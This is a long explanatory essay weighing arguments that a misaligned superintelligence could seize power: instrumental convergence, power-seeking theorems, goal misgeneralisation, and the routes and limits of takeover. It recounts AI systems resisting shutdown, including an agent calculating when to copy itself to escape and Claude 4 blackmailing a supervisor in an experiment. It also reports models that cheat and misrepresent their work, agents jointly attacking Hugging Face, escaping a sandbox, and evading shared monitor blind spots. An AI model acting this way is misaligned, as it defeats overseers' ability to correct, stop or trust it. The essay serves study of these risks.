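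Some moral realists, who believe that moral facts are true regardless of what anyone thinks, would dispute even this. They expect a superintelligence to discover those facts, as it might discover new mathematics, and then act on them.

Bostrom has several replies. The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a machine could know every moral fact and not care. Even if he was wrong, a strong enough desire for something else might outweigh the machine's moral beliefs. A machine might also be superb at planning but lack the ability to grasp moral facts. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning, and would presumably move all his dental appointments to Tuesdays.

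A moral realist could answer that a superintelligence, by most definitions, outperforms people in virtually every field, including moral reasoning. It would therefore probably understand morality, but it might not act on that understanding. A good swindler, for example, understands other people's feelings very well and uses that understanding to rob them. Even a machine that cared about doing right could come into conflict with people if what is right differed from what they want.

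### Instrumental convergence

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. Most people fill in tax returns to stay out of trouble, for example, without having a drive to do it. In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom argues that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

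The table applies Bostrom's five intermediate aims to a hypothetical agent whose only goal is to prove as many theorems as possible. For each aim, it also gives a case in which the aim would not help the agent.

| Intermediate aim | How it helps to prove theorems | When it doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Staying switched on | The agent proves nothing while it is off | A better theorem-prover will replace it |
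| Keeping the same goal | A version with another goal would stop proving theorems | Others will lend it computers only if it adopts a goal they trust |
| Becoming more intelligent | It can find harder proofs | It can already ask a reliable expert |
| Better technology | Its software searches faster | Developing the technology costs more than it saves |
| More resources | More computers can search for more proofs | Equally powerful rivals already hold them |

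An agent that aims to prove as many theorems as possible can have a strong incentive to escape being switched off, even if nobody gave it a wish to live or told it to disobey. If it proves ten theorems a day and its operators plan to switch it off in ten days, it will prove 100 more by cooperating. It could instead spend one day copying itself to an outside computer, with a 10% chance that the copy will run for ten years. It would then expect 90 theorems from the remaining nine days and 3,650 from the copy, for a total of 3,740.

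The agent will cooperate if it also considers disobeying its operators as bad as losing 5,000 theorems. But if its chance of success rises to 20%, the expected gain from the copy is 7,300 theorems, and it will try to escape. A dislike of disobedience that keeps a weak system cooperative may therefore not be enough to restrain a more capable one.

A modest goal doesn't automatically remove the problem. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check the count, since each check would slightly raise its confidence that there are 32. It would stop only if checking had a downside that mattered to it or if it preferred to do something else.

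An agent's preferences can also depend on what people ask of it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome in which its off switch stays unpressed will try to stop anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent cares about tampering with the switch only for its effects. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the example of a dog on a walk that would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found, but drops it when asked. An AI system might similarly prefer to keep proving theorems unless someone asked it to stop. Thornley's result shows that developers have to give a system this preference somehow, not that such a system is impossible.

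### LeCun's objection

LeCun's argument that the drive to dominate comes from evolution also applies to the drive to survive. Evolution weeded out animals that didn't try to stay alive, but no such process shaped AI, so on his view a machine would have this drive only if someone built it in.

He is probably right about instincts, and Bostrom agrees that a machine might place no value on its own survival. But the theorem-prover avoids shutdown without any survival instinct, because it can't prove theorems once it is shut down. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point about a household robot: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) repeats the line.

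LeCun's objection still has some force, because the calculation applies only to an agent that pursues a long-term goal with little regard for anything else. Someone would have to build that kind of agent too, deliberately or by accident.

### From useful to catastrophic

Something can be useful to an agent without being worth the trouble of getting it. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his goals, but he isn't trying to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to develop new technology first.

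In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) adds that an agent can want something without being willing to do anything to get it. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The argument for existential risk depends on agents that would seek power even if that meant permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad thinks that Bostrom and others have mostly defended the much weaker claim that power is useful. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that no existing account of what it means to "promote" a goal supports the dangerous version of the instrumental convergence thesis.

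Unlike the theorem-prover, people have many goals that restrain each other. Thorstad's comparison is therefore reassuring only if AI systems will have similar restraints.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to replace intuitions like these with a proof. They use a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing moves that earns the agent as much reward as possible.

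In one of their examples, the agent starts at a point with three exits and can't come back through any of them. One exit leads to shutdown, where the agent stays forever. Another leads to a room with one place where it can stay, and the last leads to a room with two such places. If the agent is trying to maximize its average reward over the long run, it will head for whichever of these four places gives the most reward.

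Now take any four different rewards and assign them to these places in every possible order. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only a quarter of the arrangements, so the best policy avoids shutdown in at least three-quarters of them. (The share can be higher because the agent can also alternate between two places in one of the rooms.)

The general proof swaps rewards between states. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, exchanging shutdown's reward with that of another state where the agent could remain makes that state better than shutdown. Every arrangement of rewards that favours shutdown therefore has at least one counterpart that doesn't, so optimal policies avoid shutdown for at least half of the arrangements, under certain conditions on the layout of the environment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and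 Tadepalli, raised the figure to three-quarters for the small example. It suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

The theorem answers LeCun on one point, since it shows a tendency to avoid shutdown without assuming any instinct. But it applies to optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments. "Power" here means the ability to achieve many different goals, and gaining it needn't harm anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources in ways that harm others, and say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower other agents. They also acknowledge that developers don't pick reward functions at random.

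Thorstad objects to the counting itself. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent can do nothing except count sheep. With 97 resting places in Dreamland and three elsewhere, the same counting implies that the agent would go to Dreamland and stay there in 97% of arrangements. If that is a sound prediction, the danger is easy to fix. If it isn't, because an intelligent agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then counting states is not much of a guide to shutdown either. This is a convincing reason not to read the theorem's fractions as probabilities.

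He also argues that the number of bad things an agent could want has little to do with what it does want. A man who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. Assigning his values to those outcomes at random would probably make him a criminal, but he is good because of his upbringing and his capacity to learn, not by luck. One reply is that AI systems get their values from training, and we don't yet know whether training is as reliable as a good upbringing.

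### Choosing goals at random

Gallow concedes much to Bostrom's side. He supposes that a superintelligence's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what it would probably do. Unlike the agents in the toy example, his agent can care about how it gets a result as well as about the result. For example, it might want digits of pi but dislike pausing the calculation to seize more computers. Gallow proves that in a single choice between two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either one.

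When the agent has more options or faces a series of choices, he finds three biases. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions whose results are less uncertain, to keep its present desires, and to leave itself more choices later. To see why it would keep its options open, suppose it is offered one of five prizes each day and the game ends when it takes one. The first day's prize is its favourite in only one case out of five, so it will usually wait.

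None of these biases is the same as wanting to survive. Gallow describes an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, which leads to another choice if it survives. Under his assumptions, the agent will usually play, because playing leads to more possible choices. He concludes that instrumental convergence contains "some grains of truth" but gives only weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. Southan, Ward and Semler go further on one of his points. They argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

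Tarsney partly defends the thesis. He treats power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about. He proves that, on several definitions of a "wider range", an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose more power as less. But it is often impossible to tell which of two positions gives more power without knowing the agent's goals. For example, an agent that would be happy with almost any outcome mainly wants to avoid the few it hates, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the few it likes.

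This difficulty mostly disappears when an agent could gain absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would be in the best possible position whatever it wanted, and nearly absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney expects most agents to be tempted by such power unless their prospects are already very good or the attempt would require great sacrifices. In a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for that much control, he thinks the thesis may have little predictive power. So instrumental convergence is most worrying for a system that could take over, and much less worrying for the systems in use now.

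Gallow stresses that a more likely choice can still be an unlikely one. Tarsney answers that even a 50% chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be "more than enough to worry about". But he doesn't claim that real systems will have random goals, and the formal results can't establish what goals training will produce.

### How training could produce unintended goals

The scores that developers use in training are only stand-ins for what they want. Thorstad collects some well-known failures. Researchers rewarded one simulated agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Others wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top edge when the robot let go. The robot learned to stand the red brick on end and let it fall.

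Even a training score that is always correct doesn't determine which goal an AI learns. One agent learned to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce enough to be worth collecting. When researchers moved it to an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. During training, an agent that valued keys had behaved much like one that valued only the chests.

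The same thing could happen with a coding model. Suppose developers train it on 10,000 tasks and reward code that passes automatic tests. On 9,980 tasks only working code passes, so a model that aims to write working code and one that aims to pass tests would earn the same reward. On the other 20, a trick also passes, and training rewards the model that uses it. Developers can fix the tests they know to be faulty, but the model may face new faulty tests after release.

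Examining a model's internal workings might settle what its goals are, but researchers still understand only part of those workings. Asking the model may not help either, because a system with harmful goals would have a reason to hide them.

Flaws could also pass from one model to the next once AI does most of the work of building AI, for example when one model grades answers used to train its successor. Suppose, using a made-up figure, that each generation has a 2% chance of acquiring an unnoticed flaw that all later generations inherit. After 20 generations, the current model would have about a 33% chance of carrying such a flaw. Good checks could lower the 2% or remove old flaws, but Chan and colleagues warn that reliable oversight by AI systems is still unsolved and that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee.

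A system that tried to pass on its goals would face the same difficulty as its developers, because it would have to train a successor without knowing exactly what goals the training would produce.

### MIRI's case and the case for human-like goals

MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as goal-directed behaviour, because a system that keeps finding ways round obstacles is steering towards a result. Companies are trying to build such systems because they are useful. MIRI also argues that most possible goals would be very bad for us, since humans could not survive in most of the states of the world that a superintelligence might try to create. It warns that not knowing what a superintelligence would do does not make good outcomes as likely as bad ones.

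That warning is fair, because people need air, water and a narrow range of temperatures, and a process that ignored those needs would be unlikely to meet them by accident. But counting possible goals doesn't show which ones training is likely to produce, and the power-seeking theorem has the same weakness. Most possible arrangements of letters are gibberish, yet language models write sentences because training doesn't choose among the arrangements at random. MIRI's conclusion therefore depends on a further reason to think that training would produce goals far from human values.

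Thorstad thinks that language models give us reason to expect the opposite. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people value, and developers then reward answers that people approve of. In a scenario of Russell's, a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would do this. It answered that it would not, and that its goal would be to save lives, "not to create unnecessary harm". He adds that training on a wider range of situations should leave less room for mistakes like the one with the keys.

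His argument works well against the old picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally, because current models usually understand what people mean and developers no longer have to write human values down as a formula. It is weaker as evidence about motives, because a model can answer a moral question correctly and then act differently during a task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and joined in anyway. Human approval is also an imperfect score, since people sometimes approve of an answer because they haven't noticed what is wrong with it.

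Misalignment also comes in degrees. Thorstad imagines a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. It would be misaligned, but hardly a threat to humanity. He points out that no known case of a mistaken goal comes close to one that would make an AI system willing to disempower everyone. MIRI could reply that the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because weak systems can't act on such a goal.

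### Experiments on blackmail and shutdown

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Thorstad recounts that the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

The usual objection is that the scenario was contrived. The emails supplied a threat, a secret and a deadline, so a model trained on many thrillers might have just continued the story. This is a good reason not to use the experiment to estimate how often models would blackmail real people. The objection is weaker as a reason to dismiss the result, because a model that acted out the same story while controlling a real email account would send the threat to an actual person.

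Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran a simpler test, in which they gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got round the shutdown and kept answering problems in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still got round the shutdown in 2% of runs when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

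Thorstad considers this weak evidence of danger. The experiment used one kind of task, nothing harmful was at stake, and most of the 13 models mainly complied. The researchers had also asked the models to finish the problems, so the models that carried on were partly following instructions. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the purpose of the shutdown was to wipe them and replace them with something more capable.

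That last result is hard to reconcile with a survival instinct, which should make a model resist more when it learns that it will be wiped. The result fits LeCun's view well. The original resistance looks more like a mild version of the theorem-prover's reasoning, in which shutdown matters because it interrupts a task. Clearer instructions were enough to overcome that resistance, but the task at stake was only a few maths problems.

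### Behaviour in ordinary work

By 2026 there was also evidence from systems doing real work. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done, so people have to step in. Nobody designed these situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the main objection to the blackmail experiment does not apply to them.

This is roughly what we would expect from training on imperfect scores. Training that rewards work for looking finished can also reward a model for making unfinished work look finished. This behaviour doesn't require a long-term plan, and a model that exaggerates its results to complete a task may have no goal of gaining power beyond that task. But these are only the cases that people caught. A system that hid its aims well would leave few traces in ordinary work, so the lack of reports of long-term plans is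 only weak evidence that no system has them.

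## Whether a superintelligence could take control

Even a superintelligence whose goals conflict with ours would need power to act on them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that intelligence alone doesn't provide this power. A system's power also depends on its resources, which decisions people let it make, and how well it works with people and other systems. It might gain power through a sudden bid for control, or people might gradually give it power.

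### A decisive lead

In his 2014 book, Bostrom called an advantage big enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". An AI system could have one, as could a company or government that controlled it. Whoever had it could stop every rival from catching up and become what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-maker that nobody can challenge. According to Pollock, a machine that reached strong superintelligence some months before any other might have enough time to do this.

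A lead of a few months is small at today's pace of AI progress, but it would become large if progress sped up enough. If two companies improve their AI along the same path, one six months behind the other, and the leader's progress then becomes ten times faster for six months, the follower ends that period five years of progress behind, measured at today's pace. It is still only six months behind on the calendar.

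A lead in AI isn't automatically a lead in weapons, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects it to become one quickly. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a section of *Situational Awareness*, he uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example of how decisive a technological lead can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the US-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, yet the coalition won the ground war in about 100 hours. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years.

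But the coalition had already built its tanks and aircraft. An AI system might design better weapons within weeks, but factories would still have to make them. A country decades behind can also deter an attack if it has nuclear weapons. Chan and colleagues suggest that a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one in cyberspace, which is more plausible because cyberweapons are software. They add that a rival who expected this might attack first.

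An actor with such an advantage also might not use it to take control. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't use them to take over the world.

People disagree about whether anyone could gain a decisive lead without a sudden jump in AI. In the post *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that someone could. He imagined a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive advantage. He later added a note saying that the original argument "made a big mistake", so the 30% figure deserves little weight.

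### Handing over decisions

A superintelligence would not have to seize control if people had already handed it over. Imagine an electricity company that lets an AI system balance supply and demand because it does the job better than the staff. The company stops training people for that work, which saves money. Ten years later, the managers still have the legal right to switch the system off, but doing so would cause a blackout because nobody knows how to run the grid without it.

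Sienicki and Sienicki describe this as losing influence while keeping formal authority. It resembles the "gradual disempowerment" that Kulveit and colleagues warn about. Each decision can be sensible on its own, and the harm comes from their combination.

One company could recover from this by hiring and training new people, perhaps at great expense. Delegation is also normal, since passengers let pilots fly the plane and most patients let doctors choose the drug. The loss would become permanent only if people had no realistic way to take the decisions back. That could happen if most industries depended on AI at the same time, along with the courts, ministries and armies that people would use to reverse the arrangement.

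Requiring a person to approve an AI's decisions may not prevent a superintelligence from taking control. To be useful, a reviewer needs good evidence, enough time, and the ability to change the outcome. Someone who has to approve 1,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each.

### What permanent victory would require

An AI system could gain a lot of power without people losing theirs, much as a company can become rich without taking over its country. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales therefore mostly assumes that AI systems gain substantial power and asks whether human disempowerment would follow. Human defeat would be permanent only if a hostile system kept its power for as long as anyone wanted to take it back. That would involve at least the following:

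| Requirement | How a system might meet it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Money and computers | Its owner provides them, or it earns or steals them | The owner can cut it off, and heavy computer use is hard to hide |
| Influence over people | It persuades them, pays them or gives advice they rely on | People get suspicious, talk to each other and change their minds |
| Physical means | People or machines carry out its instructions | People can refuse, and robots still can't do most physical work |
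| Resistance to countermeasures | It runs in many places, or provides services that people can't do without | People keep separate backups and can run essential services by hand |
| Working power plants and chip factories | People keep running them, or machines take over | Both need constant repairs and parts from many countries |

Getting money and computers may be the easiest part of taking control for a system that an AI company runs itself. How well the system could resist countermeasures depends heavily on how much people have delegated to AI. People can shut it down only if someone with the authority to act notices the danger.

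The last requirement is the hardest. Chips eventually fail, and data centres need constant electricity. If a system killed everyone before machines could mine, manufacture and repair everything it depended on, it would soon stop working. A system that planned ahead would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive until machines could do this work.

This makes sudden human extinction much less plausible while the economy still needs people. It offers less protection against disempowerment, because people could keep running the power plants for a system they could not remove. The protection will also weaken if companies automate mines, factories and repairs for ordinary commercial reasons, and a system could wait for that to happen.

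### Where the chain is weakest

Engineers use failure-mode analysis to work out how a machine could fail and which safeguards should prevent it. Sienicki and Sienicki apply the general idea to AI catastrophes, though they don't try to estimate how likely each failure is. For a misaligned system, they describe six things that could go wrong:

1. Training gives the system aims that its developers didn't intend.
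2. Tests don't reveal the problem, or nobody acts on the results.
3. The restrictions on what the system can do fail.
4. Companies and governments let people use it anyway.
5. People try to stop it too late.
6. The survivors can't recover.

One good safeguard can break this chain, although some catastrophes would not require every step. A person could use an obedient AI system as a weapon even if its training had gone right.

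The evidence is strongest for the early steps. Current models sometimes pursue aims their developers didn't intend, and in 2026 agents escaped from a test meant to isolate them. Research on accidents and infrastructure also shows that a local failure can spread, for instance when a power cut stops the communications that repair crews need.

The final step, to human extinction or permanent collapse, has much less evidence behind it. People live all over the world and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so a disaster that destroyed every government and bank would probably leave many survivors. Anyone who argues for extinction has to explain what would kill them, while those who argue for permanent collapse have to explain why the survivors could never rebuild, even over centuries.

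Permanent disempowerment doesn't face the same difficulty, because it could happen without a disaster and with everyone still alive. But someone who predicts it has to explain why no later generation could undo it. A superintelligence that kept resisting would be a much stronger explanation than dependence on ordinary AI systems that didn't resist.

Sienicki and Sienicki write the total risk as a sum:

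P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Here Q is the chance that people avoid every permanent loss after a catastrophe, including extinction, collapse and disempowerment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and Q is 95%. Catastrophes then add 0.5% to the risk of permanent loss. If there is also a 2% chance of permanently losing control through gradual delegation, the total is 2.5%, mostly from delegation. Better preparation for disasters would raise Q, but it wouldn't directly reduce the 2%.

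### The "normal technology" objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, deny that greater intelligence would lead to power in the way this argument requires. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They split "intelligence" into capability (what a system can do) and power (how much it can affect the world), and argue that vague talk of "superintelligence" hides this difference (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and more and more jobs to consist of directing AI.

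In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a new capability affects society only after companies have built products, users have learned to use them, and organisations and laws have changed. Each of these takes time and gives people a chance to intervene. For example, almost a year after OpenAI first released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They say that many of the limits on an AI system's power "are (and should be) external" to it, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design. They also think people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that such control doesn't seem particularly hard.

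They are right that a cleverer system doesn't automatically get more permissions. But "should be" is a recommendation, which a company can ignore. If a bank lets an AI system make payments without approval, it has removed that limit, regardless of the system's design.

The point about slow adoption also applies less to AI companies than to the wider economy, because the companies can use a new model in their own research before anyone outside has seen it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, acknowledge as another exception that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. A misaligned system wouldn't have to wait either. They also say, in a footnote to the guide, that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

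Narayanan and Kapoor also don't expect AI to do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at two skills that bear directly on takeover, forecasting political events and persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that there is no reason evolution would have made people as good at forecasting as it is possible to be. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability includes our tools, and that a good team's forecasts may already be close to the best possible.

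If they are right, an AI system couldn't talk everyone into surrendering, but it might not need to. Most people who helped it could be doing well-paid work that looked harmless and didn't seem to them to be against their interests.

### Experiments and supply chains

Chan and colleagues accept that slow experiments, regulations and missing supply chains could delay even a superintelligence. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly distinguishes faster improvement in models from the models' effects on society, and suggests that many of the barriers between the two may remain even as capabilities improve.

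This objection is strong against stories in which a superintelligence invents a miraculous weapon and uses it within a week, but weaker against a takeover that relies on existing resources such as money, computer networks and governments. Such a system would still have to keep the supply chains running, so it would probably need to control people rather than replace them, at least at first.

### Rival systems and AI defenders

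The world may have many powerful AI systems instead of one. If one company's system tried to seize power, other systems could expose it or help people stop it. This could work well if the systems were about equally capable and failed in different ways.

Suppose three AI monitors check another system's actions, and each misses one dangerous action in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But if half of each monitor's mistakes come from a blind spot that all three share, they will all miss about one in twenty, fifty times as many. Adding a fourth monitor with the same blind spot would hardly help.

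Shared flaws are quite likely, because many products use the same few models and different companies train on much of the same text. Monitors that come from different developers or use different methods should therefore protect us better than extra copies of one model.

The systems might also cooperate with each other. The agents in the Hugging Face attack cooperated, although they were supposed to work alone. They all belonged to OpenAI, so this is weak evidence that competing companies' systems would do the same. Their cooperation is more worrying for a company that uses copies of a model to watch each other.

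Rivalry also protects people only if at least one powerful side wants to protect them. European empires competed with each other for centuries, but this did little to help most of the people they colonised. AI systems with different goals might likewise decide that making a deal with each other was better than fighting. But they would also have reasons to distrust each other, and a system might gain more by reporting a plot than by joining it.

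Defenders can use AI as well. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that for years automatic tools have been better than unaided people at finding certain software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders benefited more because they had better access to their own systems. Earlier, when internet attacks were new, teenagers knocked major websites offline. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about schools, hospitals and power grids that still have weak defences, and want governments to pay for improvements. They also suggest protections outside computing, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

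These are good ideas whether or not superintelligence is possible. They work best against people who misuse AI, because defenders can then get tools about as good as the attacker's. Kapoor and Narayanan say that the best openly available models are only months behind the leaders. But if progress became ten times faster, a three-month gap would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

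A misaligned system at the leading company would be harder to defend against, because it might be more capable than anything the defenders had. If they used the same model to build their defences, those defences could share its flaws or help it.

### Why speed matters even if the explosion stops early

An intelligence explosion could increase the danger even if it stopped far short of the physical limits on intelligence. A system only needs to be ahead of the people and machines that oppose it, and a lead of five years' worth of progress might be enough. If the explosion then stopped and the followers could repeat it, they would eventually catch up. The danger would be greatest before they did, because the leader could use that time to stop them from catching up.

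Faster progress also leaves less time to notice mistakes. If people need six months to discover, understand and fix a serious fault in a model, the model might have one successor by then at today's pace. At ten times the pace, the company would have made five years' worth of progress before the fix was ready, and several later systems might have the same fault. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that slow repairs needn't cause a disaster, because existing restrictions may still work and a company can delay using the new system. But a company racing a competitor has a strong reason not to wait.

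Human oversight would probably get worse at the same time. As people did less of the research, they would depend more on AI systems to check other AI systems, and the checkers might share the flaws of the systems they check. Chan and colleagues also argue that the ordinary checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else.

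Faster AI research could also help, since AI might speed up work on safety. Systems may become superhuman at narrow subjects such as mathematics long before they are superhuman at everything, which would give people more warning. But Chan and colleagues expect progress during an explosion to outpace normal policymaking. At ten times today's pace, a year's progress would take about five weeks, so they want governments to prepare responses in advance.
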